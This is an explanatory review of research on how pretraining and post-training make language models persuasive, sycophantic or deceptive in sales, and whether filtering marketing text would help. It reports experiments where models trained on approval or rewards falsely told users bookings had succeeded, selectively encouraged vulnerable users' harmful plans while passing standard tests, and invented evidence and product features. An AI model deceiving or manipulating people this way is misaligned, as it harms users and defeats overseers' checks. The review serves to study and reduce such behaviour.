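Two experiments with people reached opposite conclusions about which kind of post-training makes a model more convincing. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny, and rate their agreement before and after. Each person read texts from one source, and all except the neutral texts were tailored to the reader's profile.

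| Source of the texts | Mean change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model, then fine-tuned on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model, then given preference optimisation | 0.185 |

The persuasive arguments came from the same Anthropic dataset. Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. Here, each pair held two arguments for the same claim, and the argument that had changed readers' ratings more counted as the better one.

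In Dalmiere and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on the arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, and preference optimisation added 0.03. But a useful gain from preference optimisation is still possible. The 95% confidence interval for its effect, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from about −0.05 to 0.06 on the attitude scale, and the upper end is most of the 0.076 that fine-tuning added. Both stages also used the same dataset, so the model may have had little left to learn from preference optimisation.

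*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse in much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. Fine-tuning two open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added a statistically insignificant 0.26 percentage points to the change in people's opinions. Having the chatbot write at least 12 replies at each turn and using a reward model to pick one added 2.32 points. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained to predict how a reply would change someone's opinion.

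The results may conflict partly because the two teams started with different models. Hackenburg and colleagues used ordinary chat models that could already argue well. Dalmiere and colleagues used a model they had just trained on conspiracy websites, because without that training it refused instructions to be more persuasive. Fine-tuning on well-written arguments may have partly repaired that model's prose. Both teams told their models to persuade, so the results show how well the models can persuade when instructed to.

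The reward model only selected among replies that the chatbot could already write, so its success is good evidence that post-training can work by selection. Using the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points, while fine-tuning on past conversations raised it by 4.89 points.

A larger difference appeared between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which Hackenburg and colleagues treat as the same size and different only in OpenAI's post-training. The newer version changed opinions by 3.50 points more, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower. If the two versions do share their pretraining, this is strong evidence that ordinary commercial post-training can affect how truthfully a model argues. OpenAI's methods aren't public, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

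The false claims were probably a by-product of saying more, rather than the reason people changed their minds. Models persuaded best when told to supply facts and evidence, which also led them to make more claims and get more of them wrong. When told to use fabricated information, Llama 3.1 405B became less accurate but no more persuasive.

Training on persuasive text can also have unintended effects. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 ordinary persuasive dialogues and then had it defend a sum of money against other agents. The model gave away 83.5% of the money, compared with 12.4% before fine-tuning. The training data had no examples of the model refusing anything, so it seems to have learned to give in. A corpus full of sales talk could likewise make a model easier to persuade, as well as pushier when it sells.

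### Rewards for selling

A company that uses a model to sell products may train it on what sells. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model read the description of an electronics product from Amazon and wrote competing sales pitches. Twenty customers simulated by GPT-4o mini chose the pitch they preferred, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the winning pitches. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

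GPT-4o then judged whether pitches for 1,024 new products misrepresented the products. The original model's pitch for one watch didn't mention the case material, while the pitch from the model trained with text feedback described the case as silicone, which wasn't in the product description.

| Model | Before | Trained on winning pitches | With text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
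| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |

El and Zou report that deceptive marketing rose by 14% when Llama was trained with text feedback, from about 23 misleading pitches to 27. They averaged three rounds of judging, which reduces noise from the judge but doesn't show how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

The link between sales and deception is also weak in these results. Misrepresentation rose most in the Qwen model trained on winning pitches, but customers preferred its new pitches to the old ones only 50.08% of the time. The Llama model with text feedback did get better at selling. In a separate test, people chose its description over the original model's in 56.2% of comparisons. Under 3% of its pitches contained misrepresentation, so most of that improvement must have come from something else.

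Rewards for profit can also teach legitimate skills. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a model trained to maximise its profit as a seller learned to find out how much buyers valued each product and to match products to the buyers who wanted them most. This shows that a model can earn such a reward in ways other than manipulation, though it doesn't prove that the seller was honest.

In both studies, the training reinforced text the model had written, so any invented details came from the model and not from new sales copy. This helps explain the small effect in the *Moloch's Bargain* experiment, because customers can seldom choose a pitch containing a lie if the model rarely writes one.

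### Rewards for approval and belief

Manipulation grew much more when the reward was someone's approval and the easiest way to get it was to deceive them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error only the model could see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and within a few rounds of training the model learned to say the booking had gone through.

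In another task, users asked for support with harmful plans, such as going back to drugs. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change.

Filtering the training data helped only partly. After GPT-4o mini removed conversations it classified as harmful, the booking model stopped lying about bookings but began to discourage users from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. As in a shop, the customer in the ticket task can't see the facts, but the model didn't need examples from shops to learn to lie. It tried different replies and learned which ones users liked.

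The incentives in this study were artificial because Williams and colleagues chose tasks in which harmful replies would often earn the best ratings. The results show what happens when users rate harmful replies highly, but they don't measure how often real users do so.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, from Microsoft Research and Princeton, studies persuasion more directly. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a model play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, while another model played the juror. After three rounds of argument, the prosecutor's reward was

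$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_3$ are the juror's estimates of the probability of conviction before and after the argument, and $r_f$ is a score for using the right format. Like the pretraining loss, this formula has no term for truth. The prompt did tell the prosecutor to be honest, and the file on each case listed all the evidence, so a judge model could identify invented claims.

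Against a juror who started at 10%, the model playing the prosecutor invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six afterwards. It also invented more in tasks it hadn't trained on. When it played a seller persuading someone to view a house, it made up more features than before training, and Qwen3-8B, the larger of the two main models, made up more than twice as many.

This is the best evidence here that rewards alone can produce dishonest selling, since the model learned to invent evidence about murders and thefts and then did the same about houses. But it doesn't measure shop tactics, because Wei and colleagues classify social proof, supply scarcity and time pressure as acceptable strategies. A seller could use all three without raising its misconduct score unless the claims were false or misleading.

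Some of the invented claims may not have been deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own false claims, even outside the trial. Wei and colleagues then trained them to spot such claims almost perfectly, but this barely reduced their misconduct.

Changing the reward worked better. When the reward included a penalty of 0.3 for each type of misconduct in a trial, the models used fewer than half as many types, though they also improved less at persuading the juror. The pretraining was identical in every case, so the reward alone made a large difference.

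All of these figures depend on simulated people. A model playing a juror may be easier to persuade with invented evidence than a person would be. In the political experiments with real people, fabrication didn't help.

### Where flattery begins

Researchers have traced sycophancy through a model's training in more detail than they have traced any sales tactic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* compares three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of their training. The table averages their scores. The final models' scores also reflect any later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

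| Behaviour | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or humours the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which is part of post-training, accounts for nearly all of the increase in flattering advice in these models. Preference training, also part of post-training, did little, raising the score in only four of nine comparisons, although many researchers blame it for sycophancy because people tend to prefer flattering replies.

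Pretraining and post-training seem to contribute about equally to models' tendency to agree with users' opinions. The questions had two options, so a model that ignored the user's opinion would agree with it about 50% of the time. The base models agreed 22 percentage points more often than that, and the final models 43 points more often.

These comparisons are less reliable than they look, because base models often don't answer questions properly. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which base models rarely gave up a correct answer when challenged without a counterargument, but models did so after post-training, which is the opposite of the first row in the table. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such conflicts are partly due to measurement. A model can change its answer because the user's opinion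 strongly influences it or because it wasn't confident in the answer, and post-training mainly changes its confidence.

A test for false scarcity would have a similar problem. If a base model writes "Only 3 left" when the prompt gives a stock of 400, it may have a habit of lying about stock, or it may just be bad at using facts from the prompt. Post-training could make the model better at using those facts without making it less willing to deceive.

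### How both stages can be responsible

Post-training with rewards can only reinforce replies that the model sometimes produces. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a version of this for flattery, showing that preference training increases flattery when flattering replies are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward replies. The same reasoning applies to replies that give the user a false deadline.

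Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Suppose that a share *p* of the model's sales pitches contain a false deadline before this training, and that those pitches all earn a reward $r_1$ while the rest earn $r_2$. The best possible result of the training is a model with a share *q*, where

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

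and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Pretraining helps to determine *p*, and the reward then multiplies the odds. The next table compares two imaginary models, one of which starts with ten times as many false deadlines, perhaps because it read more shop pages.

| False deadlines before reward training | Reward multiplies the odds by 20 | Reward multiplies the odds by 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 pitches | 17% | 99% |
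| 1 in 1,000 pitches | 2% | 91% |

What the model learned in pretraining still matters a lot with the weaker reward, but with the stronger one both models lie in nearly every pitch, so a developer would gain little from cleaning the pretraining data. If false deadlines earn less reward than honest pitches, the multiplier is below one and the same training makes the deadlines rarer.

Real training only approximates this result. A tactic that appears once in a million pitches will probably never come up during training, so the reward can't reinforce it. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, because it can add examples of behaviour the model would almost never produce by itself.

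The experiments with rewards all began with models that had already had both pretraining and ordinary post-training, so they can't show where the first few lies came from. Researchers could find out by giving the same sales training to models pretrained with and without dark-pattern text. If the habit comes from pretraining, the models pretrained with that text should start using false deadlines sooner and in response to a smaller reward.

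## Would removing marketing text from the corpus make models less manipulative?

Removing marketing text would probably not make models much less manipulative. Filtering a pretraining corpus can keep a model ignorant of specialised facts, but it has worked less well against tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up from many sources. The use of false urgency and scarcity looks more like a tendency. Nobody appears to have removed marketing text from a corpus and then measured manipulation, so this answer relies on experiments with other kinds of text. Removal would probably do little harm to a model's general ability, but cheaper remedies have better evidence.

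### Four ways to treat a sales page

Suppose a page in the corpus reads: "This kettle boils a litre in ninety seconds. Only 3 left in stock. Order today." A developer has at least four options.

| Option | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Drop the page | Nothing |
| Drop the lines | "This kettle boils a litre in ninety seconds." |
| Rewrite the page | "The kettle boils a litre in ninety seconds. The shop reports that three remain." |
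| Label the page | The original text, after a marker that means "sales pressure" |

Dropping whole product pages is the simplest option, but it also removes facts about the products. Product pages made up 11.5% of one cleaned corpus, and the manipulative tactics perhaps 0.05%. On that estimate, a developer who dropped every product page would delete more than 200 times as much text as necessary. Dropping only the lines that contain the tactics is more precise. Rewriting the pages removes the pressure but can keep a false claim about stock, because whoever paraphrases the page doesn't know how many items the seller has.

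Labelling keeps everything. The model learns to predict each token from the marker *m* as well as the earlier text,

$$p(x_t \mid m, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

so it can learn to associate the pressure with the marker. When the model is in use, the developer leaves the marker out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, compare their own method with MEDA, an earlier technique that annotates pretraining text with its toxicity. They report that theirs gives a better balance between low toxicity and general ability. A label for marketing could record only pressure, not deception.

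### What current cleaning systems remove

Two systems from 2026 already delete a lot of sales text, for reasons unrelated to manipulation. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with 0.6 billion parameters to turn raw web pages into training text. The model removes menus and footers, then either keeps the page, removes its noisy lines, rewrites it or deletes it. *UltraX* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model of the same size to write short commands, such as "remove lines 4 to 9", which a program then carries out.

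Both small models learned from larger ones that followed written rules. Yu and colleagues reused the rules that Zhao and colleagues had developed for the FineWeb corpus. Under these rules, the larger models had to discard pages that contained only product listings, coupons or a pitch for one business. On other pages, they had to remove price tags, "Add to Cart" buttons, discount codes and requests to follow or share, but keep product descriptions, even those with some marketing language, and reviews quoted from journals or magazines.

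UltraX would probably remove "Only 3 left in stock" on its own line, because its instructions list stock status among the things to remove, but it would probably keep "These kettles sell out fast, so don't wait" in the middle of a good description. Its instructions favour keeping text when in doubt, and none of its rules concerns whether a claim is true. It removed only 8.5% of the tokens in a sample of FineWeb.

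ReScraper's rewriting also tends to preserve claims. In one example, it turned a listing for a second-hand book into readable text and kept every detail, including the price. It could well keep a false stock count too.

The researchers tested only whether the two systems made models more capable, not whether they made them less manipulative. Yu and colleagues pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and tested them on 22 tasks, such as reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 0.273 with the full system and 0.250 with the deleted pages restored. Zhao and colleagues used ten benchmarks, on which cleaning FineWeb raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.1 to 46.1.

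Zhao and colleagues did, however, pretrain otherwise identical models on raw and cleaned versions of five corpora, which gives something close to the pairs of models that such a test needs. Researchers could test each pair on half-written shop pages that state the true stock. A difference wouldn't prove that marketing was responsible, because UltraX also removes menus, copyright notices and garbled text. But the test would take far less compute than pretraining new models.

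### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The best evidence for filtering comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models ignorant of subjects related to biological weapons. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the documents by searching for technical terms. Their strictest filter deleted every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a gentler version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept nearly half of them.

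The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the harder form of the biology test, which scored each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas other researchers have undone most safeguards added in post-training with a few hundred steps.

The method would suit shop text in some ways. Phrases such as "only 3 left" are highly formulaic, so a keyword search should find them easily. The search and classifier together used less than 1% as much computation as training the model, and deleting some pages by mistake did no measurable harm.

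But O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use the missing knowledge when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Likewise, a model that had never read a low-stock warning in training would see one if a client pasted in a competitor's page and asked for something similar. An agent that browses shops would often encounter such tactics.

The same study gives a reason to be careful with rewriting. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with false information, hoping to make the models even more ignorant. Adding the rewritten papers brought no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the biology test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the models guess. A neutral rewrite of a sales page could similarly leave enough for a model to reconstruct the pitch.

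### Filtering out a tendency

Filtering has a weaker record when it targets behavior. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) combined filtering with rewriting, including a prompt that turned harmful text into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why an idea is sensitive. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both this project and the one by Li and colleagues found that, after safety fine-tuning, models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to attack with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on the *Safety Pretraining* models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

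Li and colleagues deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned web corpus, plus posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. 4chan's share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models at each level.

As the share of 4chan text in the training data rose, the base models produced more toxic text but also became better at recognising it. The researchers then steered the models' internal activity away from toxicity. With steering, the models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic text than the model trained on none, although too much 4chan text reversed the benefit.

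The proposed explanation is geometric. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions to put them in, so their directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept,

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself. In a toy model, a concept's entanglement fell as its share of the training data grew. If a model has read little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with unrelated concepts, and steering away from toxicity then damages those too. In the larger models the evidence is thinner. Simple classifiers that looked for toxicity in the internal activity were only about one percentage point more accurate, on average, in the models with the most 4chan.

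Tice and colleagues similarly found that including documents about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining led to better behaviour after post-training. Together, these results make it risky to assume that reducing the amount of bad text produces a better assistant.

The 4chan results don't show that developers should keep all dark-pattern marketing text in the corpus. The smallest share of 4chan text tested was 5%, about 100 times the estimated share of text with urgency, scarcity or social proof. Fake scarcity is also harder to recognise than an insult, which a reader can identify from its wording alone, because a false stock count reads the same as a true one. A model could learn a direction for "pressure selling" from shop pages, but steering away from it would also suppress honest deadlines.

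### Which of these does selling resemble?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on knowledge because knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents. A tendency doesn't require precise knowledge, so a model can acquire it in many ways. This hypothesis is meant to reconcile a handful of experiments, and nobody has tested it on deception, but it is plausible.

By that standard, false scarcity is mostly a tendency. A model can easily learn that people hurry when something is about to run out from novels, psychology textbooks and news stories about panic buying, whereas it couldn't work out the details of an obscure laboratory technique from such general sources. A model can also learn to make false claims from rewards, as in the courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues.

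Some of the skill in manipulation is closer to knowledge of particular tricks. A model might not suggest a timer that restarts for every visitor, or generating buyers' names from a list of towns, unless its training data described them. But to remove that knowledge, a developer would also have to delete the marketing guides and criticism that explain the same tricks.

An imperfect filter would also leave a lot behind. If a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains 5 billion tokens of these tactics and a filter catches 90% of them, 500 million remain, or 0.005% of the corpus. That is enough for nearly 20 million short messages. In the brand experiment by Graf and colleagues, a share of 0.001% produced more than half of the largest effect on a base model. To get below that share, the filter would have to catch more than 98% of the tactics. The comparison is rough, because the brand experiment repeated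 the same few texts thousands of times.

Filtering could still help by making manipulation rarer before reward training begins, although a strong reward would outweigh this effect. Filtering is therefore more likely to help an ordinary assistant than a model that a company has trained to maximise sales.

### What removal would cost

Removing marketing text would probably reduce general ability only slightly. Myntti and colleagues trained 1.71-billion-parameter models, each on a single register, or type of text. The model trained only on advertisements and commercial sites was among the three worst, along with those trained on song lyrics and machine translation. All three did worse than random guessing on a set of difficult science questions.

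The researchers also trained five models on mixtures of other registers, such as instructions, descriptions and opinion, with no text from the commercial register. All five beat a model trained on the full, unfiltered range of text, and the best two also beat a model trained on FineWeb. The mixtures also left out lyrics and machine translation, so the commercial text may not be why the model trained on the full range did worse.

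None of the benchmarks asked a model to describe or compare products, so they could miss the abilities that removing marketing text is most likely to weaken. The mixture that Wettig and colleagues predicted would perform best still contained 5.3% product pages, which suggests that some of this text is useful.

Removing reviews would probably hurt performance more. The opinion register, which includes reviews and opinion blogs, was one of the best to train on, and adding it to a mixture of instructions and descriptions improved the results considerably. Fake reviews belong to the same register, and a filter that reads only the text can't reliably separate them from real ones. A developer who wanted to eliminate false social proof might therefore have to remove genuine reviews too, losing some of the most useful text in the corpus.

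A filtered model may also become worse at recognising manipulation, which matters if it shops for people or inspects websites. The 4chan experiment supports this concern, since models got steadily better at detecting toxic text as they were exposed to more of it. For dark patterns, the nearest evidence is a test of a model that had presumably read a lot about them.

In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) tested an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 on the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Californian law lets people ask what information a broker has about them. The agent followed each site's procedure for making this request, but stopped before sending it, and looked for eight dark patterns, such as needless steps and hidden information. People had labelled 100 of the sites, and the table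 shows how well the agent matched their labels.

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and definitions | 70.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| The same, plus the role of an auditor | 63.6% | 49.9% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus worked examples | 83.5% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| The same, plus step-by-step reasoning | 86.7% | 88.0% | 74.4% |

The accuracy in the first row is less impressive than it looks because each pattern was present on about 32% of the sites on average, so an agent that always answered "absent" would have been right about 68% of the time. Given only definitions, GPT-5 found 60% of the patterns, but about four in ten of the patterns it reported were not there.

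The worked examples helped most, which is encouraging for filtering. A model that had never read about dark patterns might learn to recognise them from examples in its prompt, much as the filtered biology models could use a passage they were given. But some of the examples came from the same 100 sites, which probably raised the later scores.

Even with the best prompt, the agent found only 40.5% of the cases of hidden information, but 90.9% of the needless steps. Sun and colleagues attribute many of the misses to details the agent never brought into view or lost track of between pages. More training text about dark patterns wouldn't fix those misses. The eight patterns did not include urgency, scarcity or social proof.

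If recognition does depend on exposure, a developer could delete the shop pages and keep the articles that criticise them. The parent-and-child conversations in *Safety Pretraining* suggest another option, which is to rewrite a shop page so that it quotes the low-stock warning and then explains why shops use it. Either approach would aim to make a model less likely to use these tactics unasked, but it would preserve knowledge of them, so the model could still write such text on request.

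### Cheaper remedies

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who gets it wrong has to pretrain the model again. Most other remedies work on a finished model or on the page it writes.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid manipulation in the prompt | In the sales task by Zaman and colleagues, all six models then gave misleading or false answers less than 5% of the time | The company running the model can leave the instruction out |
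| Penalise deception in reward training | The models of Wei and colleagues used fewer than half as many types of misconduct | Needs a judge that can recognise false claims |
| Add examples of good behaviour to pretraining | Tice and colleagues cut misaligned choices by more than they did by removing text about AI | Tested on dilemmas for AIs, not on selling |
| Filter the corpus | Worked for biology, mixed results for toxicity | Models can reinvent the tactics |
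| Check claims against shop records | None on language models so far | Covers only facts that the shop has on record |

An instruction in the prompt is the obvious first step because it is easy to add and takes effect immediately. It has to be specific. Chen and colleagues' general usability rules made no significant difference to generated shop components, while an explicit ban worked well in the sales task. A useful instruction would tell the model never to state a stock level, deadline or review that the client hasn't supplied.

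Post-training is harder for a client to switch off, but further training can weaken its effects. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models showed no more harmful knowledge than before. A shop that fine-tuned an open model on its own catalogue might similarly remove a safeguard against deception accidentally.

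Filtering may not keep models ignorant of sales tactics for as long as it keeps them ignorant of biology. Ignorance of biology lasts because the missing facts are numerous and hard to find, but a model can learn a sales tactic from a few examples, such as the "last chance" banners in a catalogue.

Adding good examples avoids some of these problems. Tice and colleagues say it needs no new training method and no special filtering of the rest of the corpus, and in their tests it had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The added documents could show sales assistants telling customers the true stock level and sometimes losing the sale as a result. Developers could try this in midtraining first, although OpenAI had mixed results with similar documents, so the benefit may be modest.

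Of the possible safeguards, checking claims depends least on what a model has learned. Before a page goes live, a shop's software could compare every stock count with the inventory, every deadline with the price schedule and every review with an order number. This would catch false claims whether a person or a model wrote them. It wouldn't catch vague pressure, such as "selling fast", and it wouldn't stop a shopkeeper who wants to deceive.

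A developer about to pretrain a model has little reason to keep isolated lines such as "Only 3 left in stock". Cleaning systems already remove many of them, and benchmark scores tend to rise after such cleaning. Pretraining an existing model again just to remove these lines would be hard to justify until someone has compared matched models trained with and without them and found a difference in how manipulative they are.
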